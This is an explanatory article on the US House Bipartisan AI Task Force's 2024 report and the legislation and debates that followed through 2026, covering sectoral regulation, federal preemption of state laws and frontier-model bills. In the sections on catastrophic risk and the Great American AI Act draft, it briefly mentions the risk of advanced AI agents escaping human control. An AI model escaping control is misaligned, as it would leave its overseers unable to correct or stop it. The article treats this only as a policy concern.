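# The House Bipartisan Task Force on AI's December 2024 report in hindsight

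## The task force and what its report said

The Bipartisan House Task Force on Artificial Intelligence consisted of 24 members of the US House of Representatives who spent most of 2024 studying how Congress should respond to AI. Its chair was Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and its co-chair was Ted Lieu, a California Democrat. On 17 December 2024 the group published its only report, which the members meant as a blueprint for later legislation. Three of its ideas matter most for what came afterwards: that the agencies already regulating each field should oversee AI there (sectoral regulation), that Congress could override state AI laws (federal preemption), and that developers should follow voluntary technical standards, with support from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST).

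### Members and powers

House Speaker Mike Johnson, a Republican, and Democratic Minority Leader Hakeem Jeffries created the Bipartisan House Task Force on Artificial Intelligence on 20 February 2024 and appointed twelve members each. The members included Republicans Darrell Issa and Michael Cloud and Democrats Yvette Clarke and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez. The task force says its members came from twenty House committees. That range was useful because committees do most of the drafting in Congress and each covers different subjects, so a bill on medical devices and a bill on bank supervision go to different ones. The members held hearings and roundtables through 2024 and consulted more than a hundred experts from business, government, universities and civil society.

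The task force had no power to pass laws, and GZERO Media's *House launches bipartisan AI task force* explained at the time that the group would not write legislation either. Its report could show committee chairs where members of both parties already agreed and give staff a starting point for drafting bills. The report could not require a committee to hold a vote, or an agency or company to change its practices.

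The description of what the task force would produce narrowed slightly over the year. In February the Office of the Speaker of the House (2024) promised guiding principles, recommendations and "bipartisan policy proposals". The press release issued with the report, the Office of Hakeem Jeffries' *House Bipartisan Task Force on Artificial Intelligence Delivers Report*, mentioned only the principles and recommendations. In the release, Lieu called the report "only the first step" and said of the task force's members, "we don't know what we don't know".

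Twelve Republicans and twelve Democrats negotiated the report, but Republicans alone would decide which parts of it to use. They already held the House and, as Bloomberg Government's *AI Innovation, Guardrails Outlined in Bipartisan House Roadmap* (2024) pointed out, were about to take full control of Congress and the White House. Their platform had promised to repeal President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI. In *Unpacking the Final Report of the Bipartisan House Task Force on AI*, Kudrin, Lorch and Ghaffari-Tabrizi (2025) wrote that the task force ended when it delivered the report, and they doubted that the report would shape what the new Congress did.

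### Seven principles and a test of novelty

Before turning to particular subjects, the task force set out seven principles that Steptoe's *Summary of the Bipartisan House Task Force Report on Artificial Intelligence* describes as transcending specific AI issues. In paraphrase, they ask Congress to:

- identify whether an AI issue is really new;
- promote AI innovation;
- protect people against AI's risks and harms;
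- equip the government to use AI itself;
- keep to a sectoral structure of regulation;
- proceed in increments, since the technology will keep changing;
- keep humans at the center of AI policy.

Most of these principles express attitudes. Few legislators of either party would object to innovation or to protection from harm, and the list does not rank the two for cases where they conflict. The principle about novelty is more useful because legislators can apply it as a procedure.

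It sorts the problems people want Congress to fix by how AI has affected them. If AI has created the problem, existing law may not cover it, and Congress may have to write a new law. If AI has changed an old problem, for example by making it easier to cause or harder to detect, the task is to find where existing law no longer covers it and fix that part. If AI has not changed the problem, existing law already applies, and a special AI statute would only duplicate it.

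Suppose, for example, that a bank decides mortgage applications with a machine-learning model that turns down Black applicants more often than white applicants with similar finances. Lenders discriminated long before they had computers, and the Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 already forbids it, so Congress does not need to ban it again.

AI has changed the problem, though. An examiner can question a loan officer, but a model trained on past decisions may reproduce their pattern without anyone at the bank having chosen it, and the bank may struggle to explain which inputs led to a refusal. US law already requires lenders to give reasons when they refuse credit, so the remaining gap is fairly narrow. Regulators need people and tools to test such a model and check that the stated reasons are the real ones. The task force reached much the same conclusion, recommending more expertise for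 financial regulators and keeping existing consumer protections.

The task force was more willing to consider new law on deepfakes (realistic fake images, audio or video of real people). Forgery is old, but software can now produce a convincing sexual image of a named person from an ordinary photograph, which changes who can make forgeries and who can be targeted. Laws on fraud, copyright and child sexual abuse material cover only some of the resulting harm. The options Kudrin and colleagues report include letting individuals protect "identity-based rights" in their own likeness and creating national intellectual property protections.

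The test puts the burden on whoever proposes a new law to say what existing law fails to cover. It still leaves room for disagreement, because almost any old problem looks somewhat different once AI is involved. Two legislators can agree on every fact about a lending model and still disagree about whether the change is large enough to need a statute.

### Fifteen chapters and a disputed count

The report is 273 pages long, according to Kudrin and colleagues. Its fifteen chapters cover government use, federal preemption, data privacy, national security, research and standards, civil rights, education and the workforce, intellectual property, content authenticity, open and closed systems, energy, small business, agriculture, healthcare and financial services. Each chapter has a background essay, a short set of key findings, and recommendations. Only the recommendations are advice to Congress,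 so quoting the background as advice misrepresents the report.

In the privacy chapter (pages 31 to 38), for example, the task force gave six pages of background. It described how AI companies copy data from websites in bulk, and observed that site owners' "clearly stated requests are often ignored" (page 32). It also covered companies that rewrite their privacy policies to train models on users' data, and several kinds of privacy harm, including a case in which a man bought a woman's workplace address and killed her there. After a page of findings, the task force made only two recommendations (page 38), which were to promote access to data in ways that protect privacy and to pursue privacy law that is "generally applicable and technology-neutral". Neither is a rule about copying websites. The task force added that the subject needed more work by the committees responsible for it.

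The table of contents roughly shows where the members had the most to propose. The recommendations on government use, research and standards, and education each run to four or five pages, while those on preemption, privacy, national security, intellectual property and open models take a page each. Congress can act on much of the longer material by funding programs or directing federal agencies. Several of the one-page sets concern what private companies or states may do, where the parties presumably found it harder to agree.

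The best count of the report's recommendations is 85, although its introduction gives 89. The report's overview lists them one by one, and there are 85 in the copy that the American National Standards Institute hosts. Obernolte and Lieu also counted 85 in their covering letter, and Steptoe and Kudrin and colleagues followed them. Insurance Journal's *US House Task Force Releases ‘Blueprint’ for Federal AI Responsibility* (2024) and DLA Piper's *House AI Task Force unveils report with focus on sectoral regulatory framework* (2024) use the introduction's figure of 89, which may be left over from an earlier draft. The introduction and the letter both give 66 findings, so Bloomberg Government's "more than 150 findings and recommendations" is true on either count.

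### What the members recommended

The task force took its firmest positions on the government's own use of AI. It cited a survey by the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, in which 20 of 23 agencies reported using AI, and it noted that about 80 percent of federal spending on information technology goes to maintaining outdated systems. According to Kudrin and colleagues, the task force called for requiring agencies to publish information about the data and software behind their AI systems, how developers built the models, and what the agencies use them for. If privacy or security prevented an agency from releasing the data, it would explain how it collected the data and what method it used. The task force also wanted agencies to notify people when AI helped make a decision about them, so that someone who lost a benefit, for instance, would know that software was involved.

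Three bodies would share the work. The Office of Management and Budget, the White House office that supervises federal agencies, would issue policy. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency would also have a leading role, and NIST would continue to give technical help. NIST is a non-regulatory agency within the Commerce Department. It develops measurement methods and technical guidance, and has no power to license or fine companies.

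On civil rights, the members traced biased results to "unrepresentative data, skewed data, and incomplete data". They wanted humans involved in significant decisions and said that agencies must understand how AI can discriminate and guard against it. They also wanted sectoral regulators to have the resources to deal with AI, and they backed technical standards for reducing bias. The task force asked Congress only to "explore" transparency toward the users affected by AI. Kudrin and colleagues' summary puts this more strongly, saying that AI technologies "should offer transparency" to those users. Under the government chapter, a person whom a federal agency turns down with the help of AI would get a notice, but if a private employer did the same, the report would only have Congress explore transparency.

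The chapters on private industry also use these softer verbs. In healthcare, the members expected AI to cut paperwork, improve diagnosis and speed up drug development. They found that inconsistent standards for medical data, and record systems that cannot exchange information, were holding AI back. They recommended encouraging safe, transparent and effective practices, supporting research, and creating incentives for adoption and for managing risk. A hospital could learn very little from the chapter about what it might one day have to do.

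Banks and other financial firms had used AI for years to process loans, detect fraud and trade. The task force thought generative AI could make compliance cheaper and bring services to people banks serve poorly. It worried about bias, data security and risks to the financial system as a whole, and found that smaller institutions have more trouble adopting the technology than large ones. It wanted Congress to foster responsible use and strengthen regulators' expertise. Its firmest wording was probably its call to "maintain" existing consumer protections.

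According to the report's energy chapter, training GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, took about as much electricity as 4,800 homes use in a year. Among the benefits of data centers, the members cited 560,000 direct jobs in the US in 2022 and 4.2 million jobs overall. Both figures come from the Data Center Coalition, an industry group, and the larger one includes many jobs outside data centers. The members wanted federal research into more efficient hardware and software, and better tracking and forecasting of data centers' power use. They also thought AI could help address the energy problem, for example by running the grid more efficiently or designing power plants.

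The report spends 26 pages on intellectual property but makes only one page of recommendations. The members deliberately held back because lawsuits over whether developers may train models on copyrighted work were still in the courts, and Congress could easily have interfered with them. They acknowledged writers' and artists' complaint that they often cannot find out whether a developer has used their work. They asked only for action on deepfakes and for Congress to clarify how existing law and agency activity apply to AI.

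The task force was similarly cautious about open models. The developer of an open model publishes its weights, the numerical parameters that determine how it behaves, so anyone who has them can run the model. This helps researchers and small firms, but it also helps criminals and rival states. The members did not think the evidence justified restrictions at that point, but they left room for them later and recommended that the government monitor the risks. Because a developer cannot take back published weights, monitoring is a weak safeguard unless someone has decided in advance which findings would trigger action.

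Elsewhere the members mostly proposed help. They estimated that 40 percent of US workers would need new skills within three years, and backed AI teaching in schools and new routes into technical jobs. They found that cost, poor internet connections and lack of technical knowledge were slowing the adoption of AI on farms. They also wanted Congress to watch military uses of AI closely. Much of the national security chapter was about China, which they reported was ahead of the United States in AI patent applications and journal publications.

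### What the task force left for later

Appendix IV, a single page (p. 248), lists subjects for future work. In it, the members wrote that "many issues of significant relevance to AI were not fully explored", as Insurance Journal reported. These included competition policy, supply chains, critical infrastructure and law enforcement. Fox News' *House AI task force says 'unreasonable' to expect immediate congressional action* noted that the members left such matters to House committees and future Congresses.

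Competition policy is the most surprising omission, since the task force twice came close to addressing it. In the small business chapter, it found that high startup costs make it hard for small AI firms to compete with large ones, and it considered the lower costs of open models one partial solution. It did not address whether antitrust law should be used against the large firms.

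## Regulating sector by sector, and whether that meant a light touch

The task force wanted Congress to leave most oversight of AI to the agencies that already regulate each field, such as the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) for medical devices. It said these agencies should "use their existing authority to respond to AI use within their individual domains", in a passage quoted by Fox News. Business groups welcomed this, and some commentators called it a light touch. Whether sectoral regulation is a light touch depends on how strict each agency's rules are, and some dangerous uses of AI don't clearly fall under any agency.

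The two leaders had not always agreed on the sectoral approach. Law360's *House Leaders Create Bipartisan AI Task Force* reports that Lieu had earlier called for a dedicated federal agency, staffed with experts, to regulate AI. Obernolte had said in September 2023 that Congress still needed to choose between such an agency and a sectoral approach. By the time the report came out, he had chosen the sectoral approach. He told reporters that the United States should not copy countries that were "establishing a brand new bureaucracy and a universal licensing requirement", The Hill reported.

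### The argument for using existing agencies

The argument for regulating by sector starts from the claim that the harm an AI system can do depends on how people use it. In a speech on 2 April 2025, covered in Nextgov's *Obernolte calls on fellow lawmakers to tackle sector-specific AI regulation*, Obernolte traced this claim to NIST's risk management framework, a voluntary guide for organizations that build or use AI. In 2026, according to MeriTalk's *Obernolte bipartisan sector by sector AI regulation is the way forward*, he said that a model might be unacceptably risky in a pacemaker and "completely benign" in a video game. A single rule for the model would then be too strict for the game or too lax for the pacemaker.

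The next premise is that existing agencies know their fields and already have legal powers there. FDA reviewers know how pacemakers fail, and bank examiners know how lenders discriminate. An AI regulator would have to learn this for every field that uses AI. *The 119th Congress Should Listen to the 118th on AI*, by NetChoice, a trade association for internet companies, attributes to the task force the view that it is easier to teach the FDA about AI than to build an agency that understands both AI and everything people do with it.

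An FDA reviewer can know about pacemakers without knowing how to test a neural network, so the argument needs a third premise, that agencies can share technical help. In the April 2025 speech, Obernolte said Congress could not expect every sectoral regulator to be an expert on AI. He wanted a central collection of testing methods, a pool of technical staff for agencies to draw on, and "regulatory sandboxes", which are controlled settings for testing risky systems. Without these, each agency would have to work out the same methods for itself. He later proposed that CAISI, the center at NIST that tests AI models, assemble the collection.

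The task force concluded from these premises that the country did not need a general AI regulator. That conclusion also depends on every serious danger from AI falling within some agency's field, and on the agencies having enough money and staff to deal with it.

The second condition was already in doubt on the day the report came out. Axios' *What's next for the House AI report* (2024) noted that Congress was preparing a stopgap spending bill that would keep key technology agencies underfunded. Obernolte agreed that regulators needed more resources, including money. Congress had therefore yet to fund most of the shared help in the third premise.

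### A medical device and a biological weapon

Medical devices are the best case for the sectoral approach. Before a company can sell software that looks for signs of a stroke in brain scans, it generally has to show the FDA that the software is safe and effective enough, or that it is substantially equivalent to a device already on the market. The agency can refuse permission, and it can act against the product later if it proves dangerous. A general AI regulator would have to ask many of the same questions with less medical knowledge.

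Obernolte said in 2026 that the FDA had already issued thousands of permits for AI in medical devices, MeriTalk reported. Sectoral regulation was not especially light for the companies that needed those permits, since they had to get permission before they could sell those devices.

But the FDA's authority depends on what a product is for. A patient can type the same symptoms into a general chatbot, and the FDA has probably never reviewed the model that answers, because its developer did not market it as a medical device. It becomes harder to say which agency is responsible for a model as the model becomes more general.

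A model that could help someone make a biological weapon is much harder to regulate sector by sector. Making such a weapon is already a federal crime, and laboratories that hold the most dangerous pathogens must register with the government. But these laws apply to people and laboratories. When the task force reported, no agency had the job of approving a general-purpose model before its developer released it, no matter how much information about pathogens it could provide.

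The first premise is also less useful here. The harm from an answer about a virus still depends on who uses it, since a vaccine researcher and a terrorist might ask the same question. But the developer often can't tell them apart, and no regulator is present when they ask. The best chance to prevent harm may come before release, when nobody yet knows how the model will be used. This is especially true of open models, which developers can't recall.

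The task force discussed chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats in connection with open models, which it recommended monitoring instead of restricting. The Center for AI Policy, a research and advocacy organization concerned with catastrophic risks from AI, thought this inadequate. It objected in *CAIP Commends the Release of the Bipartisan AI Task Force’s Landmark Report* (2024), published the same day as the report, that the discussion "implicitly assumes" AI will never be able to coach terrorists or rogue states effectively in building such weapons.

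"Never" is too strong, because there would be little reason to monitor a risk that could never arise. The center had a stronger case when it complained that the report lacked detail on how or when Congress would create new frameworks for new threats. If monitoring found that a model could guide someone through making a weapon, the sectoral approach alone would not determine which agency should act.

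The center proposed a new federal agency, the Frontier Artificial Intelligence Administration, with the power to issue regulations. Congress could create such a body and still leave medical software to the FDA and lending models to bank regulators. The task force's argument works well against an agency that would take over all those fields, but less well against one that would cover only the most capable models. Obernolte later accepted part of this point. In July 2026 he proposed national duties for the largest developers, including assessments of catastrophic risk, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026).

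### Small steps and demonstrable harms

Two other ideas in the report did more than the sectoral approach to make it sound permissive. One was that Congress should legislate in increments. The members wrote that it was "unreasonable to expect" a law that year to settle AI policy for good. Obernolte said more bluntly at the launch that it would be "foolish" to think Congress knew enough to pass one big bill and be done, and that the task force had divided the job into "lots of different bite-sized pieces" (Route Fifty, *House AI Task Force recommends sector-specific regs in final report*, 2024).

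The reasoning is sensible up to a point, since a detailed law about the models of 2024 might fit those of 2026 badly. A narrow statute can still impose a heavy penalty, and a series of them can add up to strict regulation. But this approach requires Congress to keep passing laws, and it had a poor record of passing any on AI. The Hill reported that members had introduced more than 100 AI bills that session and that most had failed.

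Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that works on children's use of media and technology, made this objection by comparing AI with social media. Its head of technology policy, Amina Fazlullah, accepted that no single law could deal with every consequence of AI. But she argued that Congress had also waited when social media emerged more than 20 years earlier, and that the harms of waiting were now plain. Her comments are among the fifteen that Iyer and Hendrix (2024) collected for the publication Tech Policy Press in *Reactions to the Bipartisan US House AI Task Force Report*.

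The other idea was that Congress should act on demonstrable harms, not speculative ones. This test is meant to stop Congress from restricting a useful technology because of dangers that may never appear. Deepfakes pass it easily because they have real victims. Neil Chilson, head of AI policy at the Abundance Institute, which favors new technology, praised the report for putting demonstrable harms first and for rejecting "alarmist 'AI doom' scenarios".

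The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) also supported the test, for different reasons. Its senior policy counsel, Cody Venzke, was discussing deepfakes, content authentication, digital identity and open models, where a badly aimed law could restrict lawful speech or expose people to more surveillance. The ACLU saw the test as a reason for caution in these areas, but also for much stronger action against discrimination by AI systems, which it considered a harm that was already happening.

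When Congress can act depends on what counts as demonstrating a harm. If there have to be victims first, Congress can respond to deepfakes but will be too late for a biological attack. If a controlled test can be enough, such as one in which a model reliably corrects a novice's mistakes in weapon-making, Congress could act before anyone is hurt. The second reading fits better with the task force's support for research on evaluations. It would also justify more regulation than some people who praised the standard seem to have had in mind.

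Fazlullah objected to the timing more generally. She called the report's approach "ex-post", meaning that regulators would respond after a product had done harm, and said this was "insufficient to address AI safety concerns". She wanted basic guardrails, transparency requirements and "safety-by-design" early in development. Access Now, a digital rights organization, was more positive about the report but similarly suggested that Congress require companies to assess an algorithm's effects before deploying it.

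The criticism is only partly fair to sectoral regulation. The FDA reviews medical devices without waiting for an injury, and it expects manufacturers to supply the evidence. The demonstrable-harm test, which applies when Congress considers a new law, instead puts the burden of proof on the law's supporters. So a product in a field with a strong regulator may face checks before sale, while a product outside those fields faces none until someone shows that it does harm. Fazlullah's objection is strongest for general-purpose chatbots, many of whose users are children.

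### Where the "light-touch" label came from

Fox News reported that the task force "held up a light-touch approach to regulation" as one of America's strengths in AI. The task force itself called this strength "a flexible sectoral regulatory framework". NetChoice also used the light-touch label, writing that the United States had traditionally succeeded with a light touch in technology and crediting the report with noting the advantages of "this approach".

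A flexible regulator can be strict with pacemakers and ignore video games, so "flexible" does not mean "light." Still, the "light touch" label had some basis, because the task force proposed few new duties for private companies.

Supporters of the report mostly cited its structure. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, the country's largest business lobby, said in *U.S. Chamber Applauds Bipartisan House Task Force Report on AI* (2024) that the findings and recommendations closely matched its own call for a "sector-specific, risk-based approach". NetChoice liked the focus on outcomes instead of tools, and noted that many harmful uses of AI, such as cyber theft, were already illegal.

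In *House AI Report Lays the Foundation for a Clear, Credible U.S. Vision*, Omaar and Castro of the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, praised the report for making clear what to regulate (decided by the novelty test), who should do it (the sectoral agencies) and how (federal preemption). They said the report had called for preemption, but it had recommended only studying it.

Kate Brennan of the AI Now Institute, which studies the social effects of AI and is often critical of large technology companies, welcomed the report's account of bias, discrimination and lost jobs but found "few meaningful policy recommendations" to address them. She thought the report was "heavily tipped in favor of AI adoption and acceleration", including in fields where nobody had yet shown that large AI systems do much good. She pointed to national security and energy, where AI was already spreading with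 few legislative obstacles.

The Center for AI Policy both praised and criticized the report. Its executive director, Jason Green-Lowe, called it "a significant achievement", but the center's full statement also expresses "serious reservations" about the report's neglect of catastrophic risks. Iyer and Hendrix's collection includes only the praise, which makes the center's position easy to misread. According to the center, the word "catastrophic" appears only once in 273 pages, in a footnote. The center repeated this count three weeks later in its *Hill Op-Ed*.

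A word count is weak evidence by itself, because the task force could discuss a catastrophe without using the word, and it did discuss weapons that could kill very large numbers of people. If the center is right, the report never discusses the risk of advanced AI agents escaping human control, which is a more serious omission. That risk does not belong to medicine, banking or any other sector, and it was hard to demonstrate in 2024, so a legislator who followed the report would have had two reasons to leave it for later.

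Civil-rights groups read the same report as a case for legislating soon. Damon Hewitt, president of the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law, said that comprehensive legislation "must immediately follow" and named the AI Civil Rights Act, a bill his organization supported. Maya Wiley, president of the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights, saw the report as a sign that members of both parties understood the harms. But she wanted regular testing of AI systems and a ban on biased ones, and found neither in the report. Alondra Nelson, a scholar at the Institute for Advanced Study who had led the White House science office under President Biden, called the recommendations a "roadmap" and concluded that the next Congress should act.

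These readers relied mainly on what the task force had found about discrimination and privacy. Those findings support a case for new laws, but the task force did not go that far. For private companies, it often asked Congress only to explore or encourage, as the civil-rights chapter shows. "Light touch" therefore fairly describes most of what the members proposed for private industry, but not what they proposed for federal agencies' own use of AI, or the rules that the FDA and other regulators already enforced.

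### What Congress did with the recommendations

The clearest match between a recommendation and a later law concerns deepfakes. The Take It Down Act, which President Trump signed on 19 May 2025, makes it a federal crime to knowingly publish intimate images of people without their consent, including realistic images made with AI. It also requires online platforms to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request from the person shown. The Federal Trade Commission, an existing consumer protection agency, enforces the removal rule.

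The law fits the task force's philosophy well because it addresses one harm with real victims and did not require a new agency. But the report did not produce it. Senators Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar introduced the bill in June 2024, and the Senate first passed it two weeks before the report came out. At most, the report may have helped the bill in the House.

An exact tally of enacted recommendations would not mean much, because although anyone can check whether Congress has created a recommended program, it is harder to say when Congress has finished encouraging a practice or exploring an option. But Congress had still not passed comprehensive AI legislation when Lieu and Obernolte introduced their package in April 2026, according to Nextgov's *Lieu and Obernolte introduce consolidated AI bill package* (2026).

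Obernolte had hoped for faster progress. In the April 2025 speech he urged Congress to codify the sectoral approach that year, along with other recommendations from the report. He warned that otherwise the country would soon have "50 different standards" for safe and trustworthy AI.

The package came a year later, on 27 April 2026. According to Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Obernolte Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Advance American Leadership* (2026), it combined more than 20 bipartisan proposals and sought to act on many of the task force's recommendations. The U.S. House of Representatives' *American Leadership in AI Act* (2026), numbered H.R. 8516, has six titles:

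| Title | Examples of what it covers |
|---|---|
| I. Standards and testing | CAISI; US participation in international standards bodies |
| II. Research | Shared national research resources; prize competitions; grants for research on generative AI in healthcare |
| III. Government use | AI officers in federal agencies; voluntary tracking of AI incidents |
| IV. Workers and small businesses | A research hub on AI and the workforce; help for small firms that want to use AI |
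| V. Deepfakes and fraud | Lawsuits over forged intimate images; AI-assisted financial crime; protection for whistleblowers |
| VI. Education | AI literacy in schools; scholarships; a tax break for training employees in cybersecurity |

Most of these provisions would fund, organize or study something. The whistleblower provision is one of the few that would bind AI companies directly, by forbidding retaliation against people who report problems. The section on intimate images would let victims sue, complementing the criminal penalties and removal provisions of the Take It Down Act.

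The bill's omissions are at least as important as its contents. It has no title on preempting state laws or on the developers of frontier models, and none that would write the sectoral approach into law, although Obernolte had asked for that. The sponsors were collecting proposals that already had support from both parties, which presumably excluded the most disputed subjects. At the 2026 event that MeriTalk covered, Obernolte said that any substantial AI law would need 60 votes in the Senate and so would have to be bipartisan.

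The bill comes closest to the sectoral argument in its section on CAISI. The center could evaluate AI systems and give other agencies "input and support" in managing AI risks, which is roughly the shared help Obernolte had described. The bill would authorize $10 million for this in fiscal year 2027, though Congress would still have to appropriate the money. The section would expire after six years.

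The same section would limit how much sectoral regulators could gain from the center. It would bar federal, state and local agencies from regulating a company with information that the company had shared with the center. Suppose a developer voluntarily gave the center data showing that its model made dangerous errors about drug doses. The FDA could adopt the center's testing method, but it could not use the data against the developer. The reason for the rule is that the center could not force companies to share anything, and they might refuse if sharing exposed them to enforcement. But the rule would also prevent regulators from acting on some of the best evidence the center had.

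The House referred H.R. 8516 to seven committees on the day it was introduced. As of September 2026 it had gone no further, according to LegiScan's *American Leadership in AI Act* (2026). Some of its contents advanced further as separate bills. On 25 June 2026 the House Science Committee approved ten AI bills and sent them to the full House, according to House Science Committee Democrats' *Full Committee Markup of Ten AI Bills* and Govly's *Full Committee Markup of Artificial Intelligence Bills* (2026). They included the CREATE AI Act, on shared research resources, and two education bills, the NSF AI Education Act and the LIFT AI Act, all of which overlap with parts of H.R. 8516.

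## Whether federal law should override state AI laws

The package that Lieu and Obernolte introduced in April 2026 left out preemption, although it was among the ideas in the task force's report that Congress argued about most in 2025 and 2026. The report discussed preemption on pages 23 to 30 and made one recommendation, that Congress commission a study of existing laws. The White House and members of Congress later proposed overriding state laws without waiting for such a study.

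### What the preemption chapter explained

Under the Constitution's Supremacy Clause, federal law prevails when it conflicts with state law. Congress can state in a statute which state laws it displaces, which is called express preemption. If Congress doesn't say, a court may still find implied preemption. Suppose a federal law required AI developers to keep certain test results secret and a state law required them to publish the same results. No developer could obey both, so the federal law would override the state law. A court can also decide that Congress has regulated a subject so thoroughly that it left no room for state regulation, as the Supreme Court did in 2012 with the registration of immigrants.

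Congress can also choose how much room to leave the states. The task force used two older statutes as examples. HIPAA, the 1996 health privacy law, sets a floor, so a state may protect patients' records more strictly than the federal rules do, but not less. E-SIGN, the 2000 law that makes electronic signatures valid, works more like a ceiling. A state may substitute its own rules only if they are consistent with the federal ones, so it can't require handwritten signatures.

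Congress could override state AI laws and still let states help enforce the federal rules. Under COPPA, the 1998 law on children's online privacy, the Federal Trade Commission writes the rules, but state attorneys general can also sue companies that break them.

The task force also described a moratorium, or learning period, in which states hold off on regulating AI while Congress works out what to do. It warned that such periods can become indefinite. This happened with the Internet Tax Freedom Act of 1998. Congress first barred states from taxing internet access for three years, then kept extending the ban, and made it permanent in 2016.

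The members gave arguments for and against overriding state laws. A developer usually sells the same model in every state, and fifty sets of rules are harder for a startup to follow than for a large company with a legal department. Companies may also adopt the strictest state's rules everywhere, which in effect lets one legislature govern people who didn't elect it. But states can act sooner than Congress and try different approaches, and others can copy the ones that work. If Congress overrides state laws without replacing them, people also lose the protections those laws gave them.

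Finally, the members wanted any preemption law to define AI precisely. A definition covering all software that scores or sorts people could preempt state credit or insurance rules that long predate today's models. If the definition were too narrow, states could get around it by regulating the same product under another name.

The study was supposed to come before any of these choices and cover the federal and state laws that already affect AI in each sector, so that Congress would know what it was overriding. Congress does not seem to have commissioned it. The closest later proposal is a section of the 2026 draft bill discussed below. It would require the Government Accountability Office to report on federal laws and regulations that hold back AI, but the report would not have to cover state laws.

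### Three readings of one recommendation

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, said the report "completely punts" on the growing number of state laws. In the comments that Iyer and Hendrix collected, he warned that this could make the report's good recommendations "irrelevant", because states would regulate heavily before Congress acted. He was particularly worried about laws modeled on the one Colorado passed in May 2024, which regulates AI used in important decisions about people.

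The members put off the decision, as Thierer said, but they also explained most of the ways Congress could write a preemption clause. A committee that wanted such a clause could have used the chapter as a guide.

The ACLU's Cody Venzke drew the opposite lesson, that federal law should be "a floor upon which states can build protections". This was the ACLU's position; the task force had listed a federal floor as one of several options and had not said which it preferred. Daniel Castro of the Center for Data Innovation wrote that the discussion of preemption highlighted the benefits of replacing a patchwork of state laws with a national framework. His reading covers about half of the chapter, which also described the benefits of state experiments.

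Amina Fazlullah of Common Sense Media also wanted a federal floor and complained that the report favored "a patchwork approach" to the harms of AI. Thierer similarly objected to inconsistent rules, but he wanted fewer state laws, while Fazlullah wanted Congress to support them.

### The moratorium fails twice

House Republicans chose a moratorium on 22 May 2025, when the House voted 215 to 214 to pass President Trump's tax and spending bill with a clause that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI-specific laws for ten years. The clause also covered "automated decision systems", which it defined broadly enough to include much ordinary statistical software. It contained no federal safety or consumer rules to replace the state ones.

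In the Senate, Ted Cruz, the Republican chair of the Commerce Committee, tied the ban to federal broadband money, because Senate rules required everything in the bill to concern the budget. He and Marsha Blackburn, a Republican from Tennessee, then agreed on a five-year version with more exceptions. Blackburn withdrew her support a day later and proposed removing the whole provision. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it, with only Thom Tillis of North Carolina against.

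The vote showed that hardly any senator would insist on this version of preemption, but it makes the Senate look more united than it was. Cruz himself voted to strike the ban after his compromise collapsed, and he continued to support preemption.

House leaders tried again in late 2025, seeking to add a similar ban to the annual defense bill. They dropped the idea in early December, before a vote.

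President Trump then signed an executive order on 11 December 2025. A president can't cancel a state law by order, so this one put pressure on states instead. It directed the Justice Department to set up a task force to sue states over their AI laws, and it threatened to withhold part of some states' broadband funding. It also directed the Commerce Department to list state laws it considered too burdensome. That list resembles the study the House task force had wanted, but it was meant to identify laws to challenge, and Congress had no part in it.

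In March 2026 the White House followed with a legislative framework, in which it asked Congress to override state laws that placed undue burdens on AI and to keep states from regulating how companies develop models. States would keep their general child-protection laws, their zoning powers and control over their own use of AI. The White House also recommended relying on existing agencies instead of creating a new regulator, which was the task force's view too.

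### The Great American AI Act draft

Obernolte published his own proposal on 4 June 2026, written with Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat who had also served on the task force. It was a discussion draft, meant to collect comments before they introduced a bill. According to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026), the draft builds on bipartisan legislation that came out of the task force.

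The U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026) would stop states from making or enforcing any law "specifically regulating the development" of an AI model. The ban would last three years unless Congress renewed it. Development means what happens before release, including training a model, fine-tuning it (training it further for a particular purpose) and deciding whether it is safe enough to release. States could still apply general laws, such as those on fraud or negligence, and regulate how people sell and use AI after release.

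For example, the Great American AI Act would override California's AB 2013, which requires developers to publish a summary of their training data, and part of another California law, AB 1008. Your AI Reference's *Congress unveils 269-page Great American AI Act proposing federal preemption* (2026) attributes both examples to a document from Trahan's office.

The line between development and use is hard to draw. Suppose a state required companies to test whether a chatbot gives advice on suicide before offering it to the public. The law would apply at release, so the draft would seem to allow it. But the company would have to do the testing earlier, during what the draft calls development. A court would have to decide whether the law regulates development or use, which is the kind of dispute the task force's advice on definitions was meant to prevent.

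In exchange for the ban, the draft would put federal duties on developers of frontier models, which it defines as general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. A developer with more than $50 million in annual revenue would have to publish a report on each new model and tell the government within 15 days about a serious safety incident, such as the theft of a model's weights. A developer with more than $500 million would also have to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and follow it. The draft defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage, for example through a weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping human control.

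Licensed private auditors would check twice a year whether the largest developers followed their plans and whether the plans were good enough. Fines could reach $1 million a day for each violation. State attorneys general could choose to receive the reports and could sue, much as they can under COPPA.

Much of this closely follows SB 53, a 2025 California law on frontier models that has the same computing threshold, $500 million cutoff and 15-day deadline. That helps the case for state experiments, since California had tried the rules first and Congress could borrow them, but it also helps the case for uniformity, because states have less reason to keep slightly different versions once Congress has adopted one state's rules.

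In the task force's terms, the draft combines a moratorium with a ceiling. For frontier developers, it would replace state rules on development with federal rules that states could not exceed. But its ban on state development rules covers every AI model, and most models are far too small for the federal duties to apply. A company training a small model to screen job applicants would face no state rules on its training and no new federal safety duties. For such companies, the draft would work like the 2025 moratorium, but for a shorter time.

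The draft's ban would take effect immediately, but large developers would have up to a year to publish their risk plans. States could therefore lose power over development for as much as a third of the ban's three years before the main federal duty began. The audits would also expire after three years, so Congress would probably have to decide on renewing the ban and the audits together.

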